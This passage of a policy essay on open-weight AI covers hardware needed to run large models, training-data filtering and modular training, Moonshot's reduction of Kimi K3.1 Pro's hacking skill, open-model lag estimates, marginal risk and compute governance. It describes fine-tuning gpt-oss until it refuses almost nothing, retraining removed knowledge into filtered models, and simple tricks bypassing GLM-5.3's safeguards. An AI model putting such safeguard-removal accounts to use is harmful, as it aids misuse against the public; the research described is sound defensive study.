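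Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight. To run at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit in the fast memory of graphics cards. A top-end card for a home computer has about 32 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 44 of them. A model with 27 billion weights needs 13.5 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on one card.

Running a model takes more memory than storing it, because the computer must also hold the model's intermediate results. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that this adds around 20%, and more for very long texts. The table applies the 20% figure to four model sizes, all at 4 bits per weight.

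| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Memory to run it | 32 GB cards to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 1,680 GB | 53 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 203 GB | 243 GB | 8 |
| A mid-sized model | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 16.2 GB | 1 |
| A small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | 4.8 GB | 1 |

Kimi K3's design does not avoid this. The model includes 896 specialised components, called experts, but uses only 16 at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This greatly reduces the calculation needed for each word. But the next word may need different experts, so all of them have to be available. A user willing to wait longer for each answer could keep most of the weights in cheaper, slower memory.

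Running Kimi K3 on data-centre hardware takes fewer units but costs more. An NVIDIA H200 processor has 141 gigabytes of memory and cost about $32,000 in early 2025, by Solaiman and colleagues' estimate. Kimi K3 would need 12 of them, which would cost about $384,000, not including the servers. So most individuals could download Kimi K3 but not run it at home. A well-funded business, university or criminal group could still buy the machines.

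Instead of buying expensive servers, anyone with a payment card can rent suitable ones by the hour at a modest running cost. Cloud companies often give new customers free credit, which Solaiman and colleagues warn that malicious users can also exploit. Renting usually requires an account with the company that owns the machines, so it leaves a record that running the model on a home computer would not.

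Smaller models weaken the hardware barrier further. After releasing its large R1 model, DeepSeek also published small models that it had trained on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. The version with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer and performs well for its size, though not as well as the original. If small models keep improving, hardware requirements will only delay a given ability from reaching home users.

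### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer cannot withdraw a published model or count on its size to keep people from using it, so the best time to make it safer is before the upload. Teaching a finished model to refuse requests leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from acquiring that knowledge at all. The team came from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The original idea came from EleutherAI's Stella Biderman.

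The team chose biology as its example. It used one of Meta's open-weight Llama models to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on subjects relevant to biological weapons. A program then searched the training data for those terms and kept the documents that contained too few to raise concern, which were more than 90% of the total. In the strictest version, the team discarded all the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept those that were ordinary biology. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

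O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested the models with questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need. On the existing question set, a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, nearly twice the score expected from random guessing. The team removed questions that models could answer without reading them, and added a harder version in which the model did not see the possible answers side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

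The most important result for open release came when the team tested an attack by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the material that had been removed. The models resisted for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, and that an attacker who could do this much training could cheaply do more. They expect good data to be the attacker's main difficulty. The research material and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection about real weapons would probably be harder to assemble.

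A model trained on filtered data can still use a dangerous fact it never learned if a user supplies a document containing it. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a safeguard after training helped, but no combination of defences held against every attack they tried. In other researchers' experiments, filtering also did little about toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Their attempt to go further by teaching a model false biology largely failed.

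The models were also small and, by the team's own account, weaker than other open models of the same size. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Some evidence suggests that filtering works better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered models learned medicine as slowly as if they had about 7,000 times less computation. The handicap grew with model size, but a model with 1.8 billion weights is still small.

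Developers committed to openness did much of this work. EleutherAI led the filtering and training, and the team published its code and models for others to study but withheld the documents it had filtered out. EleutherAI's attempt to build a limit into the weights themselves is in tension with the claim that limits on open models are pointless. It also lets advocates ask for something more specific than secrecy, because a developer can filter a particular body of knowledge out of the training data and still publish the weights.

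### Modular training

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, which Anthropic calls "a blunt instrument". A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to want the virology knowledge that the developer removed, but training a second large model for such customers would be extremely expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get versions with and without such knowledge from one training run. They worked at AE Studio, a technology company, in collaboration with Anthropic, and published their code.

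Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) is a method that gives the model a module for each sensitive subject, made of a small group of extra weights in every layer. When the model trains on virology text, the procedure updates the virology module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes. Most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module, so the developer can delete the module after training and leave the rest of the model working. Four modules give 16 combinations, and producing the same 16 versions of the model by ordinary filtering would take 16 training runs.

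Roland and colleagues tried this first on children's stories sorted by topic, then on a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as never training on that subject, and the deletion held up well when the researchers tried to train the subject back in. A method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model failed almost completely under the same test. GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels, which is closer to the conditions a real developer faces.

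For an open release, the developer could delete the sensitive modules, publish the rest and keep the complete model for vetted customers. Anthropic has named modular training among the promising ways to make open-weight models safer, but has not used it in its products. The published evidence so far covers only models too small to cause concern. The largest in the study had 5 billion weights, less than a five-hundredth of Kimi K3's total. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions.

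The researchers measured success by how far each model fell behind one trained on everything when tested on the deleted subject. Larger models fell further behind, but they still knew more about the subject than smaller ones did. The test also measured only how well a model predicted text about the subject, and a model that is bad at predicting articles about hacking may still be able to hack.

### Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro

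Moonshot tried something similar on a model close to the frontier. When AISI and its American counterpart tested the company's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by giving Kimi K3 a great deal of further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

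During that training, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. The company removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the two versions on its own test, which gives a model three attempts to break into real software, such as the Linux kernel, through recently disclosed flaws.

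The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version Moonshot published, without that material, solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores of 33.3% for the original Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But with the material included, the further training would have raised Kimi K3's score by about 57 percentage points, and the removal reduced that gain by fewer than 10, so the published model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

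Two things probably explain why the removal achieved so little compared with the biology experiments. First, Moonshot began with a finished Kimi K3, which already had whatever it had learned about security from its original training. Second, hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that understands a large program well enough to repair it already has much of the knowledge needed to find its weak points. Knowledge of particular viruses is easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns.

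AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot did not claim to have made the model harmless, but said it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders check old software that nobody else reviews. Maier considers that argument serious, but notes that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone will be able to download. Maier credits Moonshot with publishing the comparison, which few developers have done, and suggests that others could be asked for the same figures.

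Outside tests soon showed how much ability Kimi K3.1 Pro still had. In tests described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI had the model attack simulated company networks. On three new networks it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model to which Anthropic restricts access, although neither could get through the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not need to alter it. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), so the price of the hardware offers little protection against someone who rents it by the hour.

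Moonshot offered the model through its own service in late October and published the weights in early November. In the days between, it could still have decided to withhold the weights. AISI published its findings on 8 December, when the weights had been public for about five weeks, which limited what anyone could do with the results.

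## Existing models, future models and marginal risk

Most proposals to limit AI, including PauseAI's, concern models that nobody has released yet, so a safety advocate can support limits while accepting that nobody will ever be able to recall Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is too late to withhold the abilities of models that people can already download, but that doesn't show it is too late to withhold abilities that only a closed model has, or that no model has yet.

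This is the advocates' main reply to the "too late" objection, and its logic is sound. Whether it works for a particular proposal depends on which models the proposal covers and which harm its supporters want to prevent.

### Where the reply succeeds and where it fails

The reply fails when a proposal sets its limit below the capability of models that are already public. PauseAI's 2024 text would have stopped the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from each period on the benchmarks of the time. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. Once it was released, a ban at roughly GPT-4's level would have stopped developers from building what anyone could already download. PauseAI's later demand avoids this problem because its threshold rises.

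It also fails when public models are already good enough for the harm in question. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued this about faked sexual images of real people. Many image generators could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so preventing their spread was no longer feasible. Safeguards in a later model would not help much, because abusers could keep using the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more realistic to crack down on models fine-tuned for the purpose and on the images themselves.

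Hacking is different because attackers still gain from each better model, as the improvement from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. But that improvement also makes it harder to separate existing models from future ones. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, which was already public, so another company with enough hardware and skill could have attempted the same thing. A limit that applied only to models trained from scratch would not cover models built this way.

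The reply also holds only for a limited time. In 2023 an advocate could truthfully say that GPT-4's abilities were not yet available in open-weight models, but by the end of 2024 they were. How long the reply holds for a given ability depends on the open-weight lag, the time between the ability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one.

### How far behind open models are

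Estimates from 2026 of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones run from about two months to about ten. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) used an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when the first closed model with an equal or higher score became publicly available to when the open weights did. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. The lag was 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model.

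By 3 December, Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. No better open model had appeared, so the best one was 29 days older. A lag measured on release day is therefore about as short as it gets.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, averages the lag between open and closed models over time. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, up from three in an earlier analysis covering 2023 to October 2025.

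"Not clearly better" is a lenient test. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks and has a margin of error, so Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the same data gave a lag of six months.

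Epoch's latest estimate covers only hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had reached the level closed models were at six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was the top open model on Epoch's hacking index.

Scott Alexander's estimate in Astral Codex Ten of a roughly six-month gap is a rule of thumb. He gave no calculation, but wrote that the gap had stayed about the same for several years and probably would continue to. Six months agrees with Epoch's stricter test and hacking estimate, but is nearly twice what Raschka found for Kimi K3, which had come out the month before Alexander wrote.

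### Why benchmarks, prices and daily use disagree

Much of the variation in estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* (2026) measures, on 17 benchmarks, how many months after the first closed model the first open model reached each score level. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

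The likely explanation is that open-model developers train, deliberately or not, on tasks that resemble the public questions. But flaws in the private tests may account for some of the difference. People who run these tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the model's developer, and those companies sometimes run open models badly. Some developers of closed models have also had access to supposedly private questions, which would make their models look further ahead than they are.

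Two indexes from the same firm can also rank models differently. Before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, Willison reported that Artificial Analysis had scored the model at 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1 on the index Raschka used, which Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time.

Every estimate would be longer if it started when a company first had a model with a given ability, rather than when it released the model. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues, and developers keep some models private altogether. Outsiders can use the extra time to prepare only if the company tells someone about the ability.

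Lower prices narrow the gap between open and closed models for some users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the cost of running an attack on a simulated company network. A long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far than Opus, but a user could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, so someone with little money may do better with V4-Pro.

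People who want to run a model at home wait longer for a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of earlier frontier models within a year.

A model that scores higher on benchmarks may not be more useful in daily work. Cloutier and colleagues scored Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks but still preferred Fable for their jobs. Their reasons were that Anthropic had built better tools around its model and that developers can easily train models for public tests.

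Other users hardly notice the gap, because their tasks are easy enough for either open or closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means the best closed model can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla found that either kind of model was adequate for tasks under eight hours.

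A legislator worried about hacking needs to know how far open models lag in hacking, rather than their average lag across all skills. On short tasks that test a single hacking skill, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which implies a lag of about five months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a longer estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities.

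These figures all describe gaps that open models have already closed. A legislator would rather know when open models will match today's best closed model, and nobody can measure that until it happens.

### A rule in month 3 and a rule in month 9

Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, A, in month 0, and a developer plans to publish open weights with the same ability in month 6. A more dangerous ability, B, appears in a closed model in month 8, and open weights with that ability are due in month 14. Legislators are considering a ban on publishing weights with either ability. The table assumes that developers obey the ban.

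| Ability | Ban takes effect in month 3 | Ban takes effect in month 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A, due in open weights in month 6 | In time, by 3 months | Too late, by 3 months |
| B, due in open weights in month 14 | In time, by 11 months | In time, by 5 months |

The "too late" objection is right about one of the four cases. Legislators who pass the later ban have failed to contain A, but they can't infer anything about B from that failure.

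A shorter lag makes the timing much tighter. If open models caught up in two months, roughly as Kimi K3.1 Pro did by Raschka's measure, A would be public in month 2 and B in month 10. The earlier ban would then come too late to stop A's release, and the later one would take effect only a month before B's. Announcing a ban well in advance also gives developers a reason to publish early.

A limit on training has to come sooner than a limit on publishing. If legislators banned the training of models with ability B starting in month 3, B might never exist. A ban starting in month 9 could only stop other developers from catching up with the company that already had B. If one capable developer ignores either kind of ban, B may still reach the public on schedule, so the example doesn't show whether a ban would work.

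Something close to this sequence happened in 2026, without a ban. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated, complete software attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights in August, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests.

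The interval was about four months. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, although finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. Fasano and colleagues published their analysis through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open models. But Epoch, which does not sell models, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model at hacking.

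### What one more release adds

A timely ban may still not be worthwhile if the release it prevents would have added little danger. Kapoor and colleagues call this added danger marginal risk, defined as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. An open model that recites facts about a virus adds little marginal risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

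Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates how large the risk is without open models, and lists the defences that already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add to that risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found gaps in six. They concluded only that none of those six showed by itself that open models had made the world more dangerous, not that the studies were wrong.

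They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for faked sexual images, because a fine-tuned open model lets people without any skill make pictures of a specific person. They judged it to be low for automated searches for software flaws. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded at this with open models, and defenders could use the same tools.

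The second verdict is much less convincing now, given what GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can do. Kapoor and colleagues had said it would hold only if the balance between attack and defence did not change dramatically as models improved. A finding of low marginal risk therefore applies to the models and defences of its time, and somebody has to repeat the analysis when either changes.

The answer also depends on the baseline, which is what the analyst compares the release with. A model that looks dangerous compared with a search engine can look harmless compared with last month's open model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed service is safe, since users can often bypass its safeguards. They also acknowledge that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

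### The test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained gpt-oss until it refused almost no unsafe requests, without damaging its general ability. They gave one version extra training in biology, with access to the web, and another in hacking exercises.

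The team compared the results with those of three open model families (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" risk level in its safety policy.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, but by small margins. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Without web access, another open model usually matched or nearly matched the version OpenAI meant to publish. The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and o3 equalled or beat every version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what was possible, and this contributed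 to OpenAI's decision to publish.

Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the malicious training. The other open models would probably have scored closer to gpt-oss if they had received it too, which strengthens this conclusion. However, a real attacker might have made gpt-oss more capable than the team did, because the team's training sets were fairly small and its software tools were simple. Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for the real tasks.

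### Small steps that add up

Every release in a dangerous series can pass a test that compares it only with what is already public. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk of some harm by up to 10%. The regulator would allow ten releases in a row that each raise the risk by 10%, which together multiply it by 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

Wallace and colleagues raise this problem in their own paper and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case "a series of open-weight releases progressively push the frontier" to a dangerous level without any single large jump. Competition makes this more likely, because each company's release becomes part of the next company's baseline. Each company can then say that its own release added little risk, just as each bandit in Glover's example can say that he took only one bean from every bowl.

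A regulator could instead fix the baseline, for example by allowing risk to rise no more than 50% above its level on a chosen date. If each release raises risk by 10%, the first four would pass, with a combined rise of about 46%, and the fifth would fail, because it would bring the rise to about 61%. But if the first four models are already public, blocking the fifth prevents only about 15% of the original risk. Defenders of open models can fairly say that the fifth developer is being blamed for risk that the other four added.

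This answer about baselines is a good one for a single developer deciding whether to publish, because that choice changes only the increment, and may not change even that if a rival is about to publish something equivalent. But for a law that covers every developer, the relevant comparison is between all ten releases and none, which differ by the full factor of 2.6.

Defenders also answer that society adapts, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include the ease of defence among their steps. If each release raises the risk by 10% and better defences then cut it by 10%, ten releases leave it at (1.1 × 0.9)^10, or about 0.9 times the original level. If defences cut it by only 5% each time, it rises by more than half. The outcome depends on whether defences improve as fast as the models do, which varies by harm.

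Open models help software companies find flaws, which the companies can fix quickly. But attackers can use the same models to turn the fixes into working attacks. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had done this with security fixes for the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. For faked sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues found no defence that seemed easy.

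Alexander expects adaptation to come mainly from governments, which tend to ignore warnings and then react strongly to a first disaster. He argues that AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that a small attack at the earlier stage would lead to a ban. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack in between. The ban would also come too late to stop the release of the model used in the attack, so this approach works only if the first seriously dangerous open model is not catastrophic.

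### Greenblatt on when to withhold weights

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt avoids the problem of small steps by considering all open models at a given capability level together. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, is about models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt compares a world where such models have open weights with one where only closed models with good safeguards have this ability.

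Greenblatt estimated that the open weights would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Nearly all of these come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He put the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give an average of 30,000 deaths, so an average of 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.3% or a deadlier disease. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent people would try to cause a pandemic.

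He nevertheless thought that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. He mainly fears that much more powerful AI will escape human control, and he put the chance of that at roughly 30%. Open models might reduce this larger danger because researchers outside the big companies can study them in ways that a closed service does not allow, and because public access makes more people aware of what AI can do.

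The calculation depends mostly on the size of that danger. Greenblatt estimates that AI will kill perhaps 20% of people, which implies about 1.6 billion expected deaths in a world of 8 billion. If open weights reduced that toll by one part in 16,000, they would offset a year of the bioweapon deaths, but if they increased it by the same fraction, they would double the harm. No available evidence is precise enough to detect an effect that small. Greenblatt accepts that open models might also speed up the development of more powerful AI, and he did not fully justify his view that the benefits outweigh the harms.

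A reader challenged the main benefit in a comment on the essay, writing that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with versions of 8 to 32 billion weights. If that is typical, developers could withhold only their largest models with little loss to safety research. Greenblatt's case would also weaken if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

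Greenblatt did not recommend campaigning for these releases, and described doing so as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. But he also advised people who mainly fear losing control of AI not to campaign against them, partly because open models are popular and the fight would take a lot of resources. He preferred pressing companies to keep their safety promises, to filter virology out of training data, and to support better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

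Greenblatt thought openly releasing more capable models would probably become harmful once they could make AI research significantly faster, perhaps by speeding up algorithmic progress 1.5 times, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He was less sure about models that speed up research into new biological weapons, but thought releasing those would probably be harmful too. Even then, he doubted that a campaign would be needed, because he guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish such models. Moonshot's handling of Kimi K3.1 Pro only partly supports that guess, since the company tried to limit the model's hacking ability but still published it.

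## Which rules on AI capability remain enforceable

Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments would voluntarily hold back the most dangerous models. If they don't, a government can try to compel them, and it can act at seven points: chipmaking, large data centres, training runs, the decision to release, hosting platforms, cloud services and end users. A rule on chipmaking has to bind only a few companies, while a rule on end users has to bind anyone with a computer. Breaches generally get harder to detect later in this list. Public weights mainly obstruct the rules that apply after a model's release.

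### Chips and data centres

PauseAI wants governments to regulate AI hardware first. Its paper *Building the Pause Button* says OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 NVIDIA processors costing about $10,000 each, or $250 million in total. Very few companies can make such chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips. A modern chip factory costs $10 billion to $20 billion and depends on these few suppliers, so a secret one would be very hard to build.

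Public weights don't undermine a rule on chips, because downloading Kimi K3 doesn't help anyone make a processor. Such a rule is weakened by the chips already sold and by China's own chip industry. PauseAI reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can make AI chips without ASML's best machines, though about three years behind and with many defects. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have still trained the leading open-weight models. They might have trained better ones without the restrictions, but nobody can observe that.

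A rule on data centres applies to their owners, and PauseAI lists ten ways to detect violations, including satellite images, power consumption, customs records, inspections and whistleblowers. The time a processor takes to respond to a trusted server could also show roughly where it is. Governments could require firmware that stops a processor after a set amount of work unless its owner renews a licence. PauseAI thinks this is feasible within a year, but the owners of existing chips would have to install the firmware, and anyone planning a forbidden training run would refuse. PauseAI proposes listing every company and data centre that has AI chips and contacting them, which would probably work for most big firms but not for smugglers.

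Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, develop these ideas into a proposal for a "Compute Pause Button". PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is a co-author. Governments would agree on a ceiling for the computation in any one training run and enforce it with three sets of tools:

- Technical controls would change the chips themselves. A chip might stop at a fixed number of operations, or exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could assemble a larger cluster.
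- Traceability would come from a global register of chips and from sellers checking who their customers are.
- Regulation would include export controls and production quotas.

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that the system would collapse if any one of the three were missing. They compare it to taxation, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors check the accounts later. They chose computation as the trigger because regulators can measure it before a model exists, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. They concede that the hardware changes are not ready and that political agreement is a long way off. PauseAI doesn't expect any country to pause alone.

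### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

A limit on large training runs applies to the few companies that can afford them. Inspectors can look for their data centres, and staff can report violations. The limit remains enforceable when model weights are public, although a company can then build on someone else's model and do less training of its own.

People who train models have a better objection, that algorithms keep improving, so the same capability takes less computation every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years (10^26 / 6^2). The table extends the calculation and adds the number of NVIDIA H100 processors that could do the work in 100 days, assuming each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations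 per second.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 22 |

A site with 29,000 of these processors draws about 40 megawatts, which an electricity company will notice, while 22 of them fit in three servers. The sixfold rate is an average that may not last or hold for small training runs, but even a much slower rate would eventually have the same effect.

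DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in Cloutier and colleagues' tests, despite being trained with little computation. It uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold for its strictest duties.

The objection gained support in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California, New York and the main federal bill use 10^26 as their threshold. If Kaplan counts operations the way these laws do, their duties for frontier models would not apply to some of the most capable models in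 the world.

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that progress will make any fixed threshold obsolete. They propose that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly and lower it when models reach a given level of performance with less computation. This would work for a while, but if efficiency improves sixfold each year, the panel would have to divide the threshold by six every year to hold capability constant. A threshold of 10^25 operations would fall to 7.7 × 10^21 after four years, which two or three H100s can perform in 100 days. The rule would then apply to hobbyists, and enforcing it would require the surveillance of personal computers that Howard warned about.

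A compute limit therefore delays more capable AI by a few years, unless it also slows progress in algorithms. It might slow them somewhat, because researchers test new algorithms by training models, and Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. PauseAI admits that software is harder to control than hardware, since anyone can copy it, but points out that governments already ban some information, such as child sexual abuse material. The comparison is weak because police can recognise such images and almost everyone agrees that they should be illegal, whereas a more efficient training method is mathematics with mostly harmless uses.

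### Releasing, hosting and running a model

A developer controls every copy of its model until it releases the weights. A rule on release binds the developer, and a breach is obvious because anyone can see that the weights have been published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) gives an example of government power before release. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. A similar letter to Moonshot about Kimi K3 would not have disabled the copies people had already downloaded.

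In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because restricting these weaker models would protect little. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

A regulator can see which models a hosting platform such as Hugging Face offers and order it to remove one, but the order would have the same limited effect as the platform's own takedowns.

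Cloud companies are easier to regulate than their customers, because there are fewer of them and they keep records. A law can require them to identify customers who rent a lot of computing power and to cut off those who misuse it. Such a rule can still work for an open model as large as Kimi K3, but not for one that fits on a single graphics card, because people can run it without a cloud company. To detect misuse, a cloud company may have to inspect what its customers are doing, but many businesses choose open models to keep their work private.

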